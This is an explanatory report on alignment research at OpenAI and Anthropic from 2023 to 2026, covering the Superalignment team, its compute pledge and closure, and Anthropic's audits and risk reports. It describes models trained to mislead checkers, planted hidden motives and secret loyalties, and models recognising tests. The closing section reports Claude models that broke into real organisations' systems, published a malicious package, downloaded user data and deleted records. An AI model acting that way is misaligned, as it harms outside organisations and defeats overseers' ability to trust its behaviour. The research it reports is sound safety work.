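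Later theoretical work has explained some of the reasons. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error. They show that the student is limited mainly by the teacher's quality and the training objective, and that a student trained too long on weak labels will fit their mistakes. For one class of problems, and under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount the two disagree. In a hypothetical example, if the teacher's error were 0.30 and the disagreement 0.10 on the same scale, the student's error would be at most 0.20. A student that copies its teacher perfectly therefore has no guarantee of improvement. Better teachers also help, which is a reason to pursue weak-to-strong training together with scalable oversight.

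Evidence from practice is less encouraging so far. In 2026 Anthropic had AI systems search for better weak-to-strong methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the most effective method produced no statistically significant improvement when the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training systems.

### Helping people find mistakes

The critique work tries to make the supervisor stronger, instead of accepting a weak one as weak-to-strong training does. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also had to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the rankings to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4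 that writes critiques, with RLHF. This applied the planted-flaw idea that Leike had described in 2023 to training as well as measurement.

Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had produced on its own, and more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. The model also caught more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. Those reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. OpenAI thought that some people could surely beat the model, but the reviewers were the contractors it used to train ChatGPT.

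OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported that people helped by CriticGPT, a critic model, did better than people without it 60% of the time. CriticGPT invented more bugs than people did, but contractors who worked with it wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone and made fewer false claims than the model alone. OpenAI also reported that it was starting to bring such models into its labelling process.

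The researchers also ran the critic over ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic flagged a problem, a second contractor read the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second reviewers lowered the rating that much for only 6% of answers rated flawless. The critic was finding real problems, but the two rates are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and a confident critique may also have swayed the reviewers.

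The evaluation used short pieces of code and did not test whether training on the assisted reviews produced a better model, which is the method's purpose. The researchers also used only one round of assistance, so the recursive reward modelling in the 2022 plan remained untried.

### Making answers easier to check

Kirchner and colleagues worked on the same problem from the model's side. They first trained a model on school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people with 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging these as judging the model's earlier ones.

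The remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier with roughly a thousandth of its pretraining compute. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The researchers then instruct the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and a sneaky one for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the next round, the verifier also trains on the sneaky solutions, so it learns to reject them.

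After several rounds, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as they had judged the model's solutions before training. But the prover's accuracy improved only half as much as that of a model trained purely for correct answers, a shortfall the researchers call the legibility tax. The tax is one measure of how much accuracy might be lost under Leike's rule of discarding unexplained work.

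The method needs training problems with known answers, and the team tested it on only one dataset. Training became unstable when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover, and a verifier the same size as the prover did not become harder to fool. Others have since tried to avoid the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes training one model only for correctness and a second, a translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easy to check.

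### Looking for concepts inside GPT-4

Gao and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to study GPT-4, whereas OpenAI had earlier tried to explain single neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and the autoencoder learns to rebuild that list from a few patterns, called features, chosen from a very large set. Given a list x, it computes z = TopK(W(x − b)), where TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. It then rebuilds the list as x̂ = Dz + b. Training adjusts the matrices W and D and the list b to minimise the squared difference between x and x̂. Because only k features can be active at once, each is more likely to represent one recognisable thing.

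The largest autoencoder had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Some features had a clear meaning, such as one that responded to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. The researchers also reduced the share of features that never became active. Without their fixes, that share was up to 90% in some autoencoders, but in the largest one it was only 7%.

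To see how much the features captured, the team replaced GPT-4's internal values at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions. The model then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The researchers preferred this harsher measure to an older one, on which the same autoencoder scores 98.2%. The older score is so high because it compares the result with wiping out the layer, which badly damages the model's predictions. The researchers also criticised OpenAI's earlier method of scoring explanations, under which "stop" could pass as a good explanation of a feature that responds only to "don't stop" and "can't stop".

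OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reported that many of the features found in GPT-4 had no clear meaning. The company had no good way to check its interpretations, and it said a full map of a leading model might take billions or trillions of features. The 2023 plan had called for tools that find signs of misalignment inside a model. This paper improved the tools for looking inside a model but left the search for deception or other dangerous patterns to future work.

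OpenAI published the paper on June 6, 2024. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, pointed out the same day that two of the paper's authors, Sutskever and Leike, had left the company within the past month. The remaining researchers thanked a colleague, David Farhi, for supporting the work after the two left.

### The grant programme

OpenAI also funded outside research. Its *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced a $10 million programme with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and other research costs. Applicants did not need experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the closing date.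 Its funding priorities were weak-to-strong generalisation, interpretability and scalable oversight, which its own team was also working on.

The money would cover anything from five large grants to a hundred small ones if all of it went to grants. The announcement came before any awards, so it doesn't show who received the money, how much OpenAI paid out or what the research found. The verdict on that evidence is "cannot be checked". A published list of recipients would settle the first two questions, and their papers would help answer the third.

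### What the team did not publish

In July 2023 OpenAI said it planned to share the project's results broadly, and it partly did so. The team released code for the weak-to-strong experiments, and code and a full set of autoencoders for GPT-2, so anyone can repeat those parts on open models. Outsiders cannot rerun the GPT-4 experiments because the models and the reward-modelling data are private. For confidentiality, the weak-to-strong paper's charts omit the names of the language datasets, so readers cannot tell on which subjects the confidence loss failed.

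None of the four papers includes automated search for bad behaviour, the other half of the validation task. Kirchner and colleagues came closest with a series of attacks on their verifiers, but they searched only for wrong maths solutions that would pass as right.

The more serious gap is the stress test with deliberately misaligned models. *What is OpenAI's plan for making AI safer*, an explainer posted on the Effective Altruism Forum when the team was new, noted that the company had not yet published anything on this task. Later papers covered parts of it. Contractors planted bugs for a critic to find, and the sneaky prover was a model trained to mislead its checker. But the sneaky prover solved school maths problems, and its checker had been trained using the correct answers. The researchers did not report using interpretability tools on the sneaky prover, or hiding a harmful goal in a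 model to see whether critics and feature maps together would expose it.

OpenAI may have run such a test privately, or the team, which was short of compute, may never have reached it. The four papers don't show which happened, so the verdict on the stress test is "cannot be checked".

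## The 20% computing pledge and the closing of the team, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the work of its Superalignment team, without giving a baseline figure or a schedule. Providing the compute was within OpenAI's control, even though the team's success was uncertain. Within a year OpenAI had closed the team, and people familiar with the team's work were telling reporters that it had never received anything close to 20%.

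In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had investigated OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for The New Yorker, wrote that the pledge was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. In their account of the team, quoted at length in *OpenAI #16* in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Altman had talked about endowing a prize but began to argue for an in-house team in the spring of 2023. Leike told them that the pledge "was a pretty effective retention tool". He had been enthusiastic in 2023, when he tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

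### What 20% could mean

The words "to date" make a large difference because they fixed the pledge at a fifth of the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while the company's total capacity was growing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chips it had secured by then could supply 100 units of computing a year, and that its total capacity over the next four years was 100, 200, 400 and 800 units, or 1,500 in all.

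| Reading of the pledge | Units over four years | Share of the 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of one year's computing at the July 2023 level, spent once | 20 | about 1.3% |
| A fifth of the July 2023 capacity, held throughout | 4 × 20 = 80 | about 5.3% |
| A fifth of each year's capacity as the company grows | 20 + 40 + 80 + 160 = 300 | 20% |

The wording seems to exclude the most generous reading, unless "secured" included contracts for chips that had not yet arrived. If OpenAI had already signed contracts for the first two years of computing power in the example, a fifth of those 300 units would be 60, or 4% of the total. Many readers probably still assumed the most generous reading. The South China Morning Post reported a pledge of 20% of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", and left out the words "to date".

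In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that, according to one source, OpenAI never told the team whether to expect 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. If the July 2023 baseline is 100 units, 20% a year totals 80 units and 5% a year totals 20. If the team received one of those 20 units in each of the first three years, it would still be owed 17 in the fourth, but by then 17 units would be only about 2% of the company's capacity.

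Leaving most of the compute until the end was defensible, because the team would need it mainly to run many copies of an automated researcher, which Leike hoped to have mostly finished by mid-2026. Until then, the team needed enough compute for its experiments. But on that schedule, nobody could show that OpenAI had broken its pledge until the last year, and the company could close the team long before then.

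OpenAI also left unclear who was supposed to use the compute. It dedicated the compute to solving the problem and called the new team its "chief basic research bet", but expected many other teams to contribute. Work elsewhere in the company might therefore have counted towards the 20%, and OpenAI never explained how it would decide what qualified.

### What the team received

Kahn, the AI editor of Fortune, published his account on May 21, 2024, days after the team closed. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him it had received its compute through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter, and that its allocation never came near 20%. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects that came up between budget meetings. Leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered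 the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five sources said the team's difficulties grew worse after November 2023, when the board fired Altman and then reinstated him, while one said they had plagued the team from the start. Both accounts could be true, but they suggest different causes. A computing shortage that began in November would look like the result of a lost political battle. If the shortage was there from the start, OpenAI had probably never budgeted for the pledge.

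Four people who had worked on or closely with the team later told Farrow and Marantz that it received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Tech Brew's summary of the article slightly overstated this by putting all of it on the oldest hardware. Older chips generally have less memory and slower connections, so the percentage alone may understate how hard it was to experiment on the largest models. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

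According to the same article, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If that is accurate, it supports the source who said the shortage predated November.

The figure of 1% to 2% is far below most readings of the pledge, but not all of them. In the first year of the invented example, the team would have received one or two units at that rate, compared with 5 if OpenAI had spread the smallest total evenly and 20 if it had set aside a fifth of its July 2023 capacity. That rate would fit the pledge only if OpenAI had left most of the compute until the end. Over all four years, though, 1% to 2% of 1,500 units is 15 to 30, which includes the 20 units of the narrowest reading. OpenAI could therefore have argued that the team was on course to receive everything it had been promised, but only if capacity grew fast.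 With capacity flat at 100 units a year, the team would have received only 4 to 8 units. Murati reportedly answered that the promise was unrealistic, and she did not claim that OpenAI was keeping it.

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity in OpenAI, or both. Some may also have spoken to The New Yorker, so the two articles may have fewer than ten independent sources between them. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested equity if they criticised it, so the silence of others is poor evidence that they disagreed with these accounts. Altman said he had not known about that provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Leike made a similar complaint under his own name when he left, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

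The verdict on the pledge is "dropped". "Cannot be checked" is also defensible, because outsiders cannot tell how much computing OpenAI has used for aligning superintelligence across all its teams. In the example, 20 units are only 2.5% of the fourth year's capacity, so the company may since have used that much on the problem without trying to. But the pledge was meant to guarantee resources for a particular effort. By several accounts, OpenAI gave the team far less than a fifth, refused its requests for compute, and then closed it without announcing an equivalent guarantee for the researchers it reassigned.

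Mowshowitz considers this worse than an ordinary missed target, because the offer was OpenAI's own idea and researchers relied on it when making decisions. Leike's remark about retention gives that view some support. The company got some of the benefit of its promise in 2023, when researchers chose to stay.

### From the board crisis to the closure

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman in November 2023. Natasha McCauley, then a director, later testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team with Leike, had voted for the dismissal and told Altman himself. Most of the company turned against the board. By November 20, Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part and was threatening to quit unless the board resigned, according to *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO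 Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023). Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board.

Sutskever remained an employee for another six months but never came back to work. According to some reports he still led the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work and did not direct it after Thanksgiving. They also described Sutskever as the only team member with enough influence in the company to win arguments over compute. Leike, who had told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that all he could do was make his case to management, now had to do so alone.

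By early 2024, relations between Leike and Altman were strained. That February the Wall Street Journal described Altman's idea for a chip venture that would need five to seven trillion dollars, and many employees learned of it from the newspaper. Altman told an internal meeting that he had "looped in" the safety teams. Farrow and Marantz report that Leike messaged him, urging him not to falsely suggest that the effort had been approved.

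Sutskever announced on May 14, 2024, that he was leaving OpenAI (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). Leike resigned almost immediately afterward. Kahn dates his resignation to Friday, May 17, but colleagues were posting tributes to him by May 15, when Fortune (2024) quoted some of them. On May 17, Leike explained why he had resigned.

Jan Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" before they reached a "breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). His complaint extended well beyond his own team's computing power to OpenAI's preparation for the next generations of models, which he said should get much more of the company's effort. He listed security, monitoring and societal impact among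 the neglected subjects (Axios, 2024, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*).

Sutskever made no such criticism in public. His farewell post said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Calcalist reported that in a deposition on October 1, 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said he left because of "a big new vision" that "felt more suitable for a new company". That company was Safe Superintelligence. He also described a breakdown of trust inside OpenAI, so he may have had other reasons for leaving.

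On the day of Leike's explanation, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its wider research. The company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them. The team had lasted a little over ten months of its planned four years.

### The case for spreading researchers across the company

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on May 18, thanking him and writing that OpenAI's safety work had to keep improving as each new model raised the stakes. They said they did not yet know when OpenAI would reach its safety standard for future releases, and that it was fine if this delayed the releases. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing", and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn understood this as a move away from research on controlling future models and towards testing the ones already in development.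 Neither he nor Axios reports any reply to Leike's complaint about compute.

There is a reasonable argument for closing the team. Aaron Holmes wrote in The Information that several AI safety experts thought separating it from the rest of research might have been a mistake from the beginning, partly because separation can create an us-versus-them dynamic. Researchers who work beside the people training a model can also get a new method into use more easily. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024 and became one of OpenAI's harshest critics, said that some former members had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Three of the team's four main papers came out after it closed, although that mainly shows that OpenAI let researchers finish what they had begun.

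Holmes also thought critics had good reason to be sceptical, because the new structure appeared to put more power directly under Altman. That same month, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board. Its members were Altman and three other directors, half of the eight-person board.

A problem with the company's reply is that researchers can learn little from tests of current models about how to supervise a system whose work people cannot judge. OpenAI had created the team to answer that question, and a product group has little reason to spend scarce chips on it. A researcher in a product group also has to make the case for long-term work to a manager who has a release to ship, whereas Leike at least had his own budget to defend.

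In 2026, Farrow and Marantz asked to interview OpenAI researchers working on existential safety, which means preventing catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. According to Tech Brew's summary, a company representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." One offhand remark does not prove that nobody was doing the work, but a representative should have been able to name someone if the reorganisation had succeeded in spreading such research through the company.

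### Schulman and the departures of 2024

After Leike left, OpenAI put John Schulman in charge of its alignment research. Schulman was a co-founder who had helped create ChatGPT and write the 2022 plan. Less than three months later, in early August, he moved to Anthropic, where Leike was already working. He said he wanted "to deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work. He did not criticise OpenAI. *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that he was confident the company and his former teams would "continue to thrive without me".

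Other safety researchers were leaving too. In an interview with Goldman (2024) for *Exodus at OpenAI*, Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of AGI and that only about 16 remained by late August. Jeffrey Wu had left, as had Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, the first authors on the weak-to-strong and prover-verifier papers. Wu, Schulman and Leike had written OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan, and all three were now gone.

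Kokotajlo's count is approximate. He had left in April and was describing a loose group that extended beyond the Superalignment team, so his count does not show how many of the 25 reassigned people stayed. He thought people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, though he did not claim to know everyone's reasons. He also described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

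### The AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams

Two other groups at OpenAI did not have Superalignment's technical task, although their names or purposes suggest that they replaced it. One of them, the AGI Readiness team, already existed while Superalignment was running. Rosie Campbell, a member, testified in 2026 that the team's job was to think about the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. The team worried particularly about a few companies gaining control of most of the world's AI capability.

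Campbell said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was going to dissolve the team. The company offered team members the chance to find other jobs internally, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and she left. She thought it would be difficult to achieve OpenAI's mission "without that kind of work being done".

The Mendocino Voice's account of Campbell's testimony also places the end of the Superalignment team in late 2024. That is almost certainly a mistake, either by Campbell or in the report, since Fortune and Axios both reported the closure at the time, in May 2024. Campbell was recalling events from well over a year before and could easily have confused two reorganisations.

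Altman announced the Mission Alignment team, led by Joshua Achiam, on September 25, 2024. Its name is misleading for anyone looking for technical alignment research. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team promoted OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and that it had seven employees when the company disbanded it in early 2026. They moved to other teams, and Achiam became "chief futurist". Platformer's columnist discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, an OpenAI rival.

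OpenAI's mission alignment team lasted about 16 months. Its stated purpose continued in Joshua Achiam's new role as chief futurist, which he described as helping to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" (Panda, 2026, *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*). But without the team's seven employees, he has much less capacity to pursue that aim.

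### The Musk trial

The trial of Musk's lawsuit in the spring of 2026 might have settled the question of the 20% pledge. Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Several people involved in these events, including Murati and Sutskever, testified under oath in the case.

Press accounts of the testimony do not mention how much compute the Superalignment team received. In the closest exchange, OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether developing AI needed enormous amounts of compute. She agreed that commercial products did, but said that this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Altman's first day on the stand was mostly about money, control and his own honesty, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Sutskever testified that Musk's early push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive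 to me", according to Fortune (2026).

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers deliberately limited the subject of the trial, telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, tried to raise the New Yorker article while questioning Altman, she quickly stopped him, according to Tech Brew. The jurors did not have to decide whether OpenAI had kept its computing pledge. They sided with the company, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

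## Anthropic's research plans and the 2027 interpretability target, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its first general research plan, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), four months before OpenAI announced Superalignment. The plan set no deadline and pledged no compute. Because the company did not know how hard alignment would be, it chose a mix of research that would be useful whether the problem turned out to be easy, hard or close to impossible. It also wrote that it was not very attached to its plans, which it called "short-term bets" and was ready to change. The document therefore contains very few commitments that outsiders can hold the company to.

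### Three scenarios

In the optimistic scenario, existing methods such as RLHF and Anthropic's own Constitutional AI are already close to sufficient. Constitutional AI replaces much of the human feedback with a model's judgments of answers against written principles. The main dangers would then be misuse and social disruption, and Anthropic's alignment work would matter less. In the intermediate scenario, advanced AI could cause a catastrophe but a large scientific effort can prevent it, and Anthropic expected its research to matter most here. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people. Anthropic's job would then be to collect evidence that safety methods fail and to persuade the world's institutions to stop the development of such systems.

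The pessimistic scenario may look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, because a model that passes even hard tests may only be acting as if it were aligned. Anthropic concluded that it should assume it might be in the pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise, but did not specify what evidence would be sufficient.

Anthropic intended interpretability to supply some of that evidence. It thought that telling the two kinds of model apart was nearly impossible by other means and "merely very difficult" with interpretability. It called the work a "big, risky bet" and hoped eventually to audit a model the way a programmer reviews code.

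The plan named five other directions. Two were scalable oversight and process-oriented learning, which rewards a model for steps that people can follow and approve instead of for the result. Anthropic also wanted to trace models' answers back to their training data, to study deception by training it into models too small to do harm, and to measure AI's effects on society. It argued that much of this work needed models near the frontier, because some problems may appear only in systems close to human level. It conceded that building such models could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

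Two statements were definite enough to check, and the verdict on both is "kept". Anthropic planned "in the near future" to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. It made the commitment later that year in its Responsible Scaling Policy, though it has since rewritten the central promise. Outside bodies, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), have tested its models or reviewed its risk assessments.

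### Bowman's checklist

Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, set out the work in sequence in *The Checklist* (2024). He drew on internal discussions and published with the company's permission, but he wrote that nothing in it was "a firm commitment on behalf of Anthropic" and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. Because it is one researcher's account, the five verdicts don't apply to it. It gives an unusually concrete list of what an insider thought had to be finished, and at what stage of the technology's development.

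He organised the list around transformative AI, meaning AI that could replace people in any job they can do remotely, including AI research.

| Stage | What AI can do | What the developer has to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Not yet replace remote workers | Alignment good enough to get useful research out of AI; safeguards that prevent serious harm even if a model is trying to cause it; reliable tests for dangerous abilities; written safety cases that others can judge; strong security; readiness to pause |
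| Making AI "do our homework" | Replace remote workers, without being dramatically superhuman in most fields | A complete solution to aligning superhuman systems, or to some related problem that rules out losing control of them; security against the most capable states; constant, largely automatic testing |
| Life after transformative AI | Exceed people broadly | Nothing, because Bowman thought the big problems had to be solved by then |

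Like Leike in 2023, Bowman relied on automated researchers for the second stage and expected people to concentrate on understanding the work well enough to judge it. He asked for more than Leike in the first stage. Leike thought an inefficient research assistant would be enough, because the company would use it only internally. Bowman accepted that a company might manage with an assistant that was safe only in-house and under expert monitoring, but thought this would leave the company in "a very delicate situation", since it also has to sell its systems to survive.

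He described interpretability as one of Anthropic's distinguishing bets. Unless it succeeded almost perfectly, he expected the main evidence that safeguards were robust to come from expert and automated attempts to break them.

### A date for interpretability

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is the firmest date in Anthropic's research plans of 2023 to 2025, but "by 2027" could mean the start of that year, which is a few weeks away, or the end of it. Amodei gave no figure for "reliably" or "most", and no test for whether the goal had been met.

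In the same essay he bet that interpretability would become a true "MRI for AI", able to diagnose problems even in very advanced systems, within 5 to 10 years, or by 2030 to 2035. The 2027 goal must therefore be considerably weaker. He worried that even five years might be too long, because AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

The method he described works roughly as follows.

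1. Researchers record a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Single neurons are hard to read, as OpenAI found with GPT-2, because a model packs in more concepts than it has neurons, an arrangement called superposition.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Gao and colleagues applied to GPT-4, to separate the activations into features. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case 30 million is about 3%.
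3. Another AI system labels the features, since nobody could label millions by hand.
4. The researchers strengthen or weaken a feature and watch what changes. When they amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.
5. They trace circuits, the paths by which some features activate others. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin".

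In an audit, researchers look for features or circuits that might explain suspicious behaviour and then test the explanation. To practise, Anthropic had a "red team" plant a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and asked several "blue teams" to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Those teams might have found the flaw with their other methods alone, so the exercise provided little evidence of how much the tools added.

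### Auditing models with planted flaws

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary text. The tool uses two extra copies of the model under study. A "verbaliser" turns an activation into a written explanation, and a "reconstructor" tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, which pushes the verbaliser to put useful information into the text.

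The researchers tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors had to name the motive without seeing the training data that had planted it. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The tool's explanations can contain invented details, and it takes too much computation to run on every word of a long transcript.

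Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to hide one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of teaching the model not to confess, which made 56 models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then investigated each one 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of every run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

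With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It did best, at 58.0%, when a helper model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue, a method that requires no access to the target's internals. Five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but sparse autoencoders helped little on any group. Steering the target's activations towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

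Some tools produced useful evidence that the investigator ignored, could not separate from noise or failed to turn into a hypothesis. A stronger investigator might get more out of these tools, so the results don't set an upper limit on what interpretability can do.

*Pando* (2026), another test on models with planted behaviour, found that when models explained themselves faithfully, questioning them worked at least as well as every interpretability method tested. Access to a model's insides helped only when the tool picked out the features that drove the decision. But a dangerous model may not explain itself honestly. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five prompting techniques never detected a planted loyalty, even when the auditors knew what triggered it. Detection rose modestly once they knew whom the model was loyal to. This shows why auditors want to look inside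 models, but it doesn't show that current tools would have found the loyalty.

All these experiments use flaws that researchers planted, usually through brief, narrow training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether a tool's success on such flaws carries over to behaviour that arises naturally.

Anthropic has nevertheless begun to use the text-producing tool before releases, in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In a simulated coding task that gave Claude the chance to do damage, the tool's explanations showed signs that the model recognised a test 16% of the time, although its written reasoning never mentioned one. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a common coding benchmark, and under 1% in real conversations. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

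### Sabotage risk reports

On October 28, 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. They judged this risk "very low, but not completely negligible". They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection.

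Anthropic's policy did not yet require such a report, because the requirement applied only to more capable models. Anthropic's internal stress-testing team and METR saw unpublished evidence and wrote reviews. Both accepted the report's conclusion but questioned some of its arguments and evidence. The exercise led Anthropic to change its training to make models' written reasoning more faithful.

Regular Risk Reports followed in 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of the February report. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but recommended larger, better-designed staff surveys, as well as indicators that would give earlier warning.

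By August the rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low". In thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz read Anthropic's argument as supporting "very low" and thought the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. He praised Anthropic for disclosing mistakes it could have kept quiet, and noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review.

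Mowshowitz disagreed outright with two of the report's claims. Anthropic thought it somewhat likely that it would limit the harm from widespread misalignment it had not detected, but he replied that a company is unlikely to have mitigated a problem it has missed. Anthropic also considered its threat analysis, built around eight routes to catastrophe, sufficient, but he argued that ruling out those eight does not rule out other routes.

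Mowshowitz thought Claude models probably have little ability to misbehave covertly for now, but he was sceptical of the evidence. It comes largely from tests, and a model that could act covertly might also hide that ability in tests. Anthropic admits that several of its other claims would fail if this claim were false. Mowshowitz also doubted that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, because it had recently missed some until it went back and looked.

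### Break-ins during security tests

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. It found a fourth in August, and a later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

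Anthropic gave a fuller account on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then got into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
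- An internal research model broke into outside accounts under the impression that it was on a replica of the internet, and stopped when it realised that it was not.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

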